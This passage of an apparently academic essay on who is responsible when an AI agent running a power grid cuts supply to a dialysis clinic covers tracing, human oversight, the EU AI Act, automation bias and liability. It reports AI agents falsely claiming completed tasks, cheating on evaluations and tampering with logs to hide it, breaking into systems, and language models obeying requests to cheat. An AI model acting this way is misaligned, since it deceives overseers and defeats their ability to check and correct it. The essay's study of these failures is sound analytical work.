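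In the chemical scene, greater harm made models more likely to intervene, except for those that already did so almost every time, as it should if they were responding to a moral reason. But across the three scenes, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scene. Models could also be wrong to stand firm. In a scene about a financial service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on giving a customer details of the data policy after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

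A choice that depends mainly on phrasing hardly fits an understandable pattern of reasons, although wording influences people's moral choices too, and Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfect consistency. The evidence is also limited, since three scripted scenes cannot show how an agent would behave in open-ended work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical scene but 0.21 on the financial one, so competence in one setting was a poor guide to competence in another. A grid company could not infer from good results on chemical leaks that its agent would give proper weight to a clinic.

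*Beyond Personhood* (2024) raises a further doubt, using conditions for responsibility proposed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. One condition is control over the choice, and a system can represent moral judgements in detail without controlling the matters they concern. This is a good objection to blaming a chatbot for what its users do, but a weaker objection to blaming the grid agent, which can operate the breakers.

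### Whether an agent can own what it does

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot own their acts, because responsibility requires commitments and nothing can be committed to an act that has no meaning for it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to them, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet classes language models with the thermometer.

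He also denies that a model's variability amounts to choice. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and software usually draws one at random. The grid agent might therefore disconnect one district in one run and a different district in the next, without anything in the system endorsing either selection.

Keshet is right that randomness does not create ownership. His claim about meaning is harder to establish, because he relies partly on older arguments about programs that manipulate symbols without contact with the world, whereas a grid agent reads sensors and operates breakers. Functionalists, who define mental states by the role they play in a system, would also reject his distinction between meaning for the system and meaning for its users.

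A model's explanations of its choices are weak evidence of ownership. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that their justifications clustered in the two highest stages of a scale of moral development, but some of the models chose actions that fitted lower stages. If the grid agent reported that it had weighed the patients' lives, that report might have little to do with how it selected the district.

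Blaming the agent is also difficult in practice, because it can produce an apology but its next run will be no different unless someone stores the lesson in its memory, changes its instructions or retrains the model. It is also unclear whether the families would be blaming the model (which thousands of other operators may use), the single run that cut the power, or the installed system with its tools and records. Only the people who maintain that system can ensure that the blame has any effect.

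### Kant, Floridi and the argument from optimisation

Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" for a rational being's capacity to bind itself by principles it has endorsed. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that no current AI system has this capacity, and that calling a system "autonomous" after an accident draws attention away from the people who set its goals and permissions. They also use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between moral agents, who have duties, and moral patients, who can be harmed. In their view, AI systems are at most patients.

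Floridi also argues that something can be an agent without having a mind, because it can respond to its surroundings and change them without understanding anything. This explains how the grid agent could cause harm without being blameworthy. But neither he nor Kant offers a test an engineer could use to determine when a machine has become blameworthy.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims to have a proof that language models trained in the usual way cannot cross it:

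1. A system governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one.
2. Developers train language models partly on human preferences. People rank the model's answers, a second model converts the rankings into a single score, and training adjusts the first model to raise that score.
3. A single score makes every value exchangeable. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction.
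4. A system that always maximises its score never truly stops. A refusal is just the output that scores highest.
5. Such a system therefore cannot be governed by norms, and responsibility stays with people.

One objection is that this argument would also apply to people, since they pursue wealth and status too, and natural selection shaped their brains. Sarma replies that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced mechanisms that work on different principles. People do not calculate their reproductive success before each decision, and they can stop pursuing a goal.

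The same reply seems to be available for language models. Training selected parameters that produced high scores, but a deployed model can run those parameters without calculating the training score before it acts. If selection can give a brain mechanisms that do not themselves maximise anything, showing that a model has no such mechanisms would require examining the model, not just how it was trained.

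Step 3 is also not fully justified. If user satisfaction can never add more than 50 points, it can never outweigh 100 points for accuracy. Sarma also holds that a system has no real boundaries if it gives them up under enough pressure, but many people would break a promise, or cut power to a clinic, to prevent a far greater disaster. Sarma could answer that these people still have other boundaries they would never cross, but also concedes that no outside observer can confirm that such a capacity is present. Applied evenly, the test would leave many people's standing in doubt. The failures Sarma describes, such as invented court cases and flattery of users, are good reasons not to trust current models with norms, but they do not prove that the task is impossible.

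### The analogy with companies

People already hold some non-human agents responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that an organised group can be responsible in a way that does not reduce to the responsibility of its members. His work with Pettit explains how a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three directors of the grid company vote on whether to install the agent, under a rule that the company goes ahead if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

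| | Is it reliable enough? | Are the savings large enough? | Is there an adequate back-up? | Should the company install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company installs the agent although every director thinks it should not. Blaming the directors one by one would overlook that the decision came from the way the company combines their judgements.

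List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI systems, like companies, are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so they might also qualify as responsible under certain conditions. He thinks consciousness bears on whether AI systems deserve a stronger moral status, a possibility he calls "very hypothetical".

Other functional accounts do not require consciousness either. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) defines responsiveness to reasons as the ability to adjust behaviour to new information or reasons, and argues that language models have it. This definition is too broad because it includes a satellite navigation system that changes its route when a road closes. A better functional account would require a response to moral reasons in particular. To meet that requirement, current models would have to do much better on tests like the one by Libert and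 colleagues.

The company is a counterexample to Keshet. A company can make and break commitments, although it has no mind apart from its members' minds. But those members understand moral reasons, and they can change the company's rules when a court fines it. An AI agent has no members who could do this. The analogy therefore suggests that a responsible agent doesn't need a single mind of its own, but it doesn't show that an agent can be responsible when nobody inside it understands anything.

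List also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if its makers have designed it to be moral or someone has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, objects that moral design is too demanding a requirement and that there are other ways to check quality. It adds that such an agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. On a power grid, the test results make moral design hard to demonstrate, so List's rule would in practice require an agreement, which would make a company answerable for the power cut, not the agent.

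### Personhood as a bundle of duties and rights

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a set of duties and rights that a community assigns, together with a stable way to identify whoever holds them. They think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes something a person. A community can assign some of these duties and rights without others, so it could make an AI agent open to sanctions without giving it a vote. It could also let the agent sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

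They cite two precedents. In maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it if the owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in recognition of its place in the life of the local Māori people. Neither status depends on a belief that the ship or the river can think. The ship has duties to others, while the river's status mainly gives other people duties towards it.

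The proposal is aimed especially at agents without an identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If such an agent harms someone, the victim may find nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues considered requiring every agent to have a human owner or guardian, but owners die, guardians disappear and shell companies conceal who is in charge.

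This approach could give a victim a defendant, but it does not show that the defendant deserves blame. A court can sell a ship to pay a debt, for example, even though the ship has done nothing wrong. Leibo and colleagues would consider this distinction between liability and blame unhelpful because they treat all personhood as a status that communities confer, but it still matters to the patients' families.

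### What sanctions on an agent could achieve

A sanction can compensate victims, deter future harm, remove a dangerous agent, correct its behaviour or satisfy a desire for punishment. Few sanctions on an AI agent would do all of these.

| Sanction | What it could achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Taking money from a fund or insurance policy held for the agent | Compensation for victims | Pays only up to the amount held |
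| Withdrawing the agent's registration | Keeps it out of lawful business | Someone may copy it under a new identity |
| Shutting it down | Stops that installation from doing more harm | Other copies keep running, and people may depend on the service |
| Retraining it or changing its permissions | Makes a repetition less likely | People must do the work and check the result |

The fund has a precedent in the Roman *peculium*, money that owners let enslaved people use for business. The owner was liable only up to the value of that money. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" of registered capital or insurance. They also cite an argument that agents with property can be deterred because they have something to lose. Deterrence works only if the prospect of a loss changes what the agent does. Many agents would have to be trained or instructed to protect their balance, which might also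 give them a reason to hide their mistakes.

Deregistration works only if the agent can be recognised when it returns. This is harder with software than with people, who cannot easily change their bodies or histories, because an operator can copy the agent in minutes and present it as a new one. Leibo and colleagues propose giving agents lasting identities and restricting new agents from operators under sanction. They also suggest that an agent's supervisors and its organisation could bear part of the penalty. If the supervisor is a person, this may deter better than penalising the agent alone, because the person can foresee the penalty and check the agent more carefully.

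Shutting the agent down is the most reliable way to stop a particular installation, but it is hardest to do where people depend on the agent most. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent embedded in critical infrastructure to a bank that is too big to fail. If the grid company has no tested replacement, a court order to shut the agent down may cause another power cut.

Punishing the agent might also narrow the retribution gap for people who want to see a penalty. People who think a company was careless would find it a poor substitute for punishing the company.

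### Whether personhood would protect owners

The main practical objection is that owners would use the agent's personhood to avoid responsibility. Suppose the grid company registers its agent as a legal person and gives it a fund of €1 million. The power cut causes €20 million of harm. If the fund is the only source of compensation, the victims bear €19 million of the loss, while the company keeps what it saved by using the agent. Its managers could also say that the agent made the decision, an evasion Medsker and Virmani warn about.

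Leibo and colleagues reply that owners can already escape responsibility. An owner may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did, and a victim cannot sue an agent that has no legal standing. A fund or an insurance policy would at least guarantee some payment. Their proposals also allow action against any identifiable operator.

This reply is convincing only if the agent's liability is added to that of the people behind it. Victims could then collect from the fund first and still pursue the company for the other €19 million. The Roman model instead caps what the owner owes. Leibo and colleagues, who work at the AI developer Google DeepMind, also assume that the companies providing the underlying models already meet their obligations. If those companies don't, penalizing the agent could leave the cause of the harm in place.

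The case for legal personhood is therefore strongest when nobody can find the agent's owner. The grid agent has an operator with an address, assets and a licence that can be revoked, so making the agent a legal person would give the patients little more than compulsory insurance could.

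## Tracing responsibility back to developers, operators and supervisors

If anyone is responsible for the power cut at the clinic, it must be the people who built, installed and supervised the agent. None of them chose the clinic's district for the cut, so any case against them has to start with something they did earlier.

### How tracing works

Tracing explains a person's responsibility for an act by pointing to an earlier choice. The driver with epilepsy, for example, is responsible for the collision because he chose to set off. This holds only if, when he made that choice, he met the control and knowledge conditions and could have foreseen that kind of harm. Both requirements apply to the time of the earlier choice, so it does not matter that nobody could predict or stop the agent's selection of a district.

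The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that the foresight requirement is met less often than philosophers assume. In one of his examples, a teenager deliberately becomes a jerk because jerks seem popular. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off staff with casual cruelty. Most people would blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. A researcher who chose a training method years before anyone connected a language model to a power grid is in a similar position. The company that connected the model last spring had a better chance of foreseeing the consequences. Tracing therefore works best for recent and specific choices.

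Responsibility is also easier to trace because the common failures of AI systems are well known. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) lists several, including poor performance in conditions unlike the training data, confident fabrication, and changes in how people behave once a machine does part of their job. Anyone who deploys a system knowing this has a duty to anticipate such failures and watch for them. The post recommends milder judgement for harm that was truly unforeseeable, but the business would still have to put things right quickly. In the grid case, that would include restoring the clinic's supply and telling the families what happened.

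*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military AI, makes the stronger claim that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". It also warns against using machine outputs to shield people from moral responsibility. The claim is plausible for accountability, since institutions have to set it up, but less plausible for blame. If the developer, the company and the staff all took proper care and the agent still cut off the clinic, there was no deliberate or negligent choice to blame anyone for.

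### Five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes organising this search by sorting the human decisions behind an AI system into five layers. The Brighter Side of News describes his paper in *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The table applies the layers to the grid.

| Layer | What people decide | Example from the grid | Who decided |
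|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | Disconnect as few megawatts as possible, whoever uses them | Operator |
| Training | Data, model design and feedback | Whether tests included failed lines and protected sites | Developer |
| Deployment | Purpose, permissions and safeguards | Which breakers the agent can open | Operator |
| Instructions | What to ask for | "Keep the grid in balance" | Control-room staff |
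| Continuing care | Monitoring and repair | Whether to update the list of clinics and investigate near misses | Operator and developer |

At each layer, Hilbert would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility under the applicable law. Assessing harm includes asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. A party is not liable just because it is part of the chain.

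The objective in the table is a serious fault by this test. It gives a dialysis clinic the same weight as a car park if each uses 50 kilowatts, and the company could easily have given medical sites more. If the objective were sound but the list of clinics were a year out of date, the fault would be in continuing care. If a controller had told the agent to ignore site restrictions until a storm passed, her choice would deserve scrutiny, as would the company's decision to let one controller remove a safeguard. On Hilbert's approach, neither contribution automatically cancels the other.

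Finding the cause is harder than identifying the decision. Investigators could replay the evening's sensor data in a simulator and change one thing at a time, but they would need many runs because an agent's output varies. If the agent cut off the clinic in 92 of 100 runs with the old list and in 3 of 100 with a corrected one, the list would clearly have mattered. This test requires the original model, instructions and data, which the companies may not have kept.

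Hilbert acknowledges four obstacles: several firms may have jointly produced the harm, the evidence may be inside an opaque system, later modifications may have changed the system's behaviour, and lawsuits take years while the system keeps running. The fifth layer is especially important for agents because operators often reconfigure them after installation. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that debates about AI have focused on who authored an act and, to a lesser extent, on who must justify it. Duties of care have received less attention. In the grid case, such a duty would make someone responsible for checking the list every month, before any harm occurs.

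### Meaningful human control

Hilbert's layers help after an accident. Meaningful human control is a standard that a company can apply before one. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.
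- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

A controller who approves every command without understanding it may satisfy neither condition, while an agent that runs unsupervised for a week could satisfy both.

The company can test tracking in a simulator by moving the clinic to a neighbouring district while keeping electrical demand the same everywhere. If the agent still cuts off the same district, the patients' need for power did not affect its choice.

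*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes proximal reasons, which bear on the immediate action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly and still fail to track its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, each cut the grid agent makes might be a good response to a shortage, yet over a year most of the cuts might fall on one poor district because its equipment is cheapest to reconnect. Nobody at the company would have approved that as a policy, and a controller who checked the cuts one at a time would probably never notice the pattern.

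Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. If the company cares only about its costs, an agent that follows the company's wishes perfectly will neglect the clinic. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track reasons that actually count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate its operator. He also raises the difficulty that if everyone has a reason to keep dialysis machines running, tracking that reason does not identify anyone in particular as responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that people's roles give them reasons of their own. The grid company has a special reason to protect the clinic because it controls the clinic's supply.

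On the grid, tracing may be the harder condition to meet. Knowledge is split between the developer and the company, so possibly nobody understands how the model behaves on that particular network. Two people who each understand half of the system do not meet the condition, which requires one person who understands all of it. The company would have to train or hire such a person and give them enough authority to delay the installation.

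### Setting limits before the agent acts

In September 2026, Baum and colleagues published their account of anticipatory oversight, which starts from a dilemma about supervising agents. If a person reviews every action, the agent saves little work, but if they review only the overall pattern, the harm may be done before the pattern becomes visible. Baum and colleagues propose supervising mostly before and after the agent's run, and intervening live only in cases that the supervisor has specified in advance.

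The main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. She values mentoring and would never have agreed to this, but she had not written that preference down.

She should therefore give the agent a "normative agenda", an explicit and revisable statement of the conditions under which it may act. An agenda usually has four kinds of content, which for the grid might be:

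- Purposes: keep the network stable, and restore lost supply as quickly as possible.
- Boundaries: never disconnect a listed medical site without approval from a person.
- Considerations: spread the cuts fairly between districts, and give weight to people who depend on electricity for their health.
- Escalation triggers: alert the control room if the data conflict, if no permitted cut would be enough, or if one district has lost power three times in a month.

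The agent then acts within the agenda, and the supervisor inspects the results and revises the agenda for the next run. Something also has to make the agent comply with the agenda. Baum and colleagues describe three complementary means: training the agent to respond to the agenda, building limits into its decision software, and placing limits outside that software. A breaker that rejects any unapproved command for a listed site is an outside limit, and it works even if the agent has misunderstood everything else.

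Baum and colleagues use the agenda to work out who must answer for a harm. If the agenda or the inspections were careless, the supervisor may deserve blame. If the agenda was sound but the system failed to follow it, the developer must answer. If everything worked as intended and someone was harmed anyway, the supervisor still owes an explanation but does not deserve blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject this last result, because he thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues reply that taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons, and that the supervisor had the opportunity to take them beforehand.

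The reply works for the research leader but is harder to apply to the grid. Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to a single person supervising one or more agents. They exclude cases where the supervisor is an institution, several people share the supervision, or agents negotiate with each other. A grid company is an institution with shifts of controllers and several suppliers. It could still write an agenda, but it would need another way to determine which of its people must answer for it.

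The agenda could also turn into paperwork that gives an illusion of control, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. They cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents to expose their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some of the agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An inspector who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed this. Baum and colleagues conclude that if current systems cannot meet the requirements for effective oversight, operators should postpone high-risk deployments. If a company installs the agent anyway, that decision is an early choice to which responsibility can be traced.

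### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include safety components used in running the electricity supply. Article 14 requires the provider, roughly the developer in the grid case, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

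- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the grid company, to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duties are split according to what each firm knows, but both must do their part, because an override is useful only if the developer has built it and the grid company has someone on shift who is trained to use it.

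Some of the listed abilities do not suit an agent that runs a power grid. Stopping it halfway through restoring the network, for example, may be more dangerous than letting it finish. Article 14 partly allows for this by requiring oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with the article and that, for agents, live supervision alone may not satisfy it. They leave open whether a deployment that fails their standard would also break the law. It is also unsettled whether an operator who writes a detailed agenda has modified the system substantially enough to take on the provider's duties.

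Engineers need something more specific than the article's list. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) treats a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility a person is assigned and the control they have. Using its method, engineers compare what a system does with what each person around it can see and change, then turn each mismatch into a design requirement. On the grid, they might find that the controller is responsible for stopping bad cuts but sees a cut only after it happens. The requirement would be to delay cuts to certain sites or to take that responsibility away from her. In a user study, experts rated documents produced with the method higher than those from a standard approach on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and nobody has yet validated the method on a real industrial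 project.

### Accepting responsibility without fault

When every earlier choice was reasonable, tracing finds nobody to blame. Two philosophers argue that someone should, or at least could, step forward anyway.

Trystan Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that computing professionals are morally entangled with the systems they make, much as parents are with their children. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, even a parent who supervised her properly ought to apologise and offer to pay, because the child's act is too closely connected with the parent's own life and role to ignore. Goetze thinks that designers likewise have reason to take responsibility for harm their systems do, even when the designers are blameless.

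This fits a small team that built a system together and thinks of the system as theirs. It is less clear whether it fits someone who spent three months labelling data for a language model and had never heard of the grid company. Entanglement also gives the families no power to demand anything from a designer who feels no such connection.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for an AI system's harm, before or after it occurs, just by declaring that they are, much as they can change what is permissible just by giving consent. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects that version and defends only the acceptance of answerability. His narrower claim is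 easier to accept, because blame is a response to a fault and agreeing to be blamed does not put someone at fault.

But if people can take responsibility at will, others can make them scapegoats. The grid company could add a clause to its employment contracts making the controller on duty responsible for everything the agent does. A junior controller who needs the job would sign, and after the power cut the managers would send her to meet the families.

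Kiener's comparison with consent suggests how to limit this abuse, though it does not remove the danger. Accepting responsibility, like consenting, should not count if the person is coerced or misinformed. The person also needs access to the records and the authority to change the system, because otherwise she cannot give an explanation or promise that anything will improve. A chief executive could meet these conditions, but a controller on the night shift usually could not. Kiener also holds that responsibility is not a fixed quantity. If that is right, one person's acceptance does not reduce anyone else's share, so the managers could not use the controller's signature to excuse themselves.

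### Whether supervisors can carry the burden

Article 14 and many company policies rely on a person who watches the system and intervenes when it goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this job for decades, mostly in aviation and process control, and their findings are discouraging. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the work, taking over in an emergency, while depriving them of the practice they need to stay good at it.

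Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestions were right, but only about 20 per cent when they were wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

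Training may not stop supervisors from over-relying on automation. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and found that both novices and experts do this, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. Legally requiring supervisors to remain aware of the tendency may therefore change little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can make faulty systems appear legitimate.

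These studies mostly concern systems that give a person one recommendation at a time. Agents are harder to supervise because they do much more and work faster. On 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified to a United States Senate subcommittee about agents that had broken into computer systems without authorisation. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), he warned that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

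*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports from the same testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about five working weeks to read them all. Painter added that the agents had spent days trying to conceal how they cheated on the tests, including by interfering with logs. Even a supervisor with time to read everything could therefore have received a misleading record.

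Other witnesses at the hearing doubted that people will be able to follow the reasoning of future agents. A senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Liu quotes him as answering "Minus 12 months." He was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning, when researchers studied it in 2025, was not entirely in English. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, predicted that if companies automate AI research, people will be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI systems and will depend on explanations those systems write. He described this forecast as conditional, and he had left OpenAI partly because he distrusted the company. But a grid controller already faces a milder form of the problem when her only information about a cut comes from the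 agent's own summary.

Automated monitoring can help, since software can check 70,000 messages in minutes, but the monitor is another system that somebody chose, configured and tested. If it fails to flag a dangerous command, an investigator has to ask who decided what it should flag and how they checked that it worked. Companies may not have made these decisions formally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an AI safety campaign newsletter from Secure AI Now, reports that METR knows of no AI company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents it uses internally. That does not show how grid companies behave, but they often have less AI expertise than AI developers.

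The evidence supports giving supervisors a narrower job. A controller can reasonably be responsible for deciding on a cut that the agent has referred to her with a clear question, the relevant facts and enough time, but she cannot be responsible for noticing one bad command among thousands. If her employer assigns her that task and she misses a bad command, the employer is responsible for the failure.

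### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

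One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so the operators believed it was closed. Early accounts focused on operator error, although the designers had given the operators a misleading display. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Because of automation, they had little practice at doing so in those conditions.

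Operators in a crumple zone are sometimes at fault themselves. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. American investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for failing to supervise its operators. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but so were the people who had designed a job that involved watching for hours while a machine did almost everything correctly.

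In the grid case, the controller on duty had a stop button and a few seconds to use it. This suggests that any blame she deserves should be for failing to do something an attentive person in her position could have done in that time. The rest of the inquiry should focus on whoever decided that a few seconds would be enough.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments suggest that a crumple zone is most likely to form when both the person and the machine make mistakes. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. The researchers varied which one was driving, which was supposed to correct the driver's mistakes, and which made an error. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was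 the person or the machine. When both did, participants blamed the person more, even if the person was only the back-up.

In the grid case, the agent selected the wrong district and the controller failed to stop it, so both could appear to have made a mistake. The results suggest that the public would then mostly blame the controller. But Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence Brings Responsibility*, found that participants assigned some responsibility to an AI driving assistant even though they described it as a tool.

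An AI system's output can also change how people judge a human mistake. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI system had missed it too, and in others the AI had flagged it. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

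| Missed condition | AI also missed it | AI flagged it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% | 22.9 points |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% | 15.2 points |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. People can reasonably judge a doctor more harshly for overlooking a warning, but how much more harshly should depend on how reliable the warning was. An AI system that flags half of all healthy scans gives a doctor little reason to change her mind. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made some of them more lenient in the brain-bleed case. The percentages are a poor prediction of actual verdicts because participants read short summaries and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together.

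Still, a radiologist who expects harsher treatment for disagreeing with an AI system has an incentive to agree with it, even when she thinks it is wrong. Similarly, a grid controller could leave an agent's doubtful cut in place because overriding it would make any resulting blackout look like her decision. Fear of blame would then reinforce automation bias and make the supervisor less useful as a safeguard.

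The person who gives an agent its goal is further from the harm than the supervisor, and this distance seems to affect behaviour. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants rolled a die and received more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About three-quarters were honest when they had to write explicit rules for what to report, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they just had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

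A goal such as "maximise profit" let people benefit from a lie without having to state it. Köbis and colleagues also compared how human and machine agents responded to written requests for outright cheating. The human agents complied in about 25 to 40 per cent of cases, and the language models in about 60 to 95 per cent, depending on the model and the task. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier and small sums of money, so the figures may not apply to current agents or to physical danger.

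The experiments are still a reason to examine instructions closely when tracing an agent's act. Suppose the grid company told its agent to "minimise the cost of outages", and the agent learned that power cuts were cheapest in districts where few people claim compensation. A manager could truthfully say that she never asked for cuts there, but she chose a goal that allowed them and could have ruled them out. If the company kept a record of the goals it considered and the warnings it received, an investigator could tell whether she had overlooked the risk or had preferred not to spell it out.

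## Who pays and who is punished under the law

A court can order a company to pay for the power cut at the clinic without finding that anyone deserves blame. It can also conclude that a company behaved badly but award the patients' families nothing because they could not prove what the law requires. What they must prove depends on the kind of liability.

| Kind of liability | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Usual defendant | Where proof tends to fail for an AI agent |
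|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, harm, and a causal link | Operator, sometimes the developer | Everyone took reasonable care, or nobody can show which omission mattered |
| Product liability | A defect, harm, and a causal link | Developer | One bad choice may not amount to a defect |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | That the defendant carried on the activity and it caused the harm | Whoever the rule names | The rule does not cover the harm, or the harm had another cause |
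| Criminal liability | A prohibited act and, usually, a guilty state of mind | Any person or company | Nobody intended the act or knew of it |

### The agent as a tool

American law does not treat software as a legal agent, meaning a person who acts for someone else. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, which classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted on its own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had claimed that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answers. The tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer.

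This rule identifies a defendant, but that defendant does not necessarily have to pay. If a human controller carelessly cut off the clinic, the grid company would have to compensate the families even if its managers had done nothing wrong, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. Courts have no equivalent rule for tools. When a ladder collapses, the injured person has to show that someone used it carelessly or that it was defective. The company could therefore be less liable for the same mistake if it replaced the controller with an AI agent.

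### Negligence

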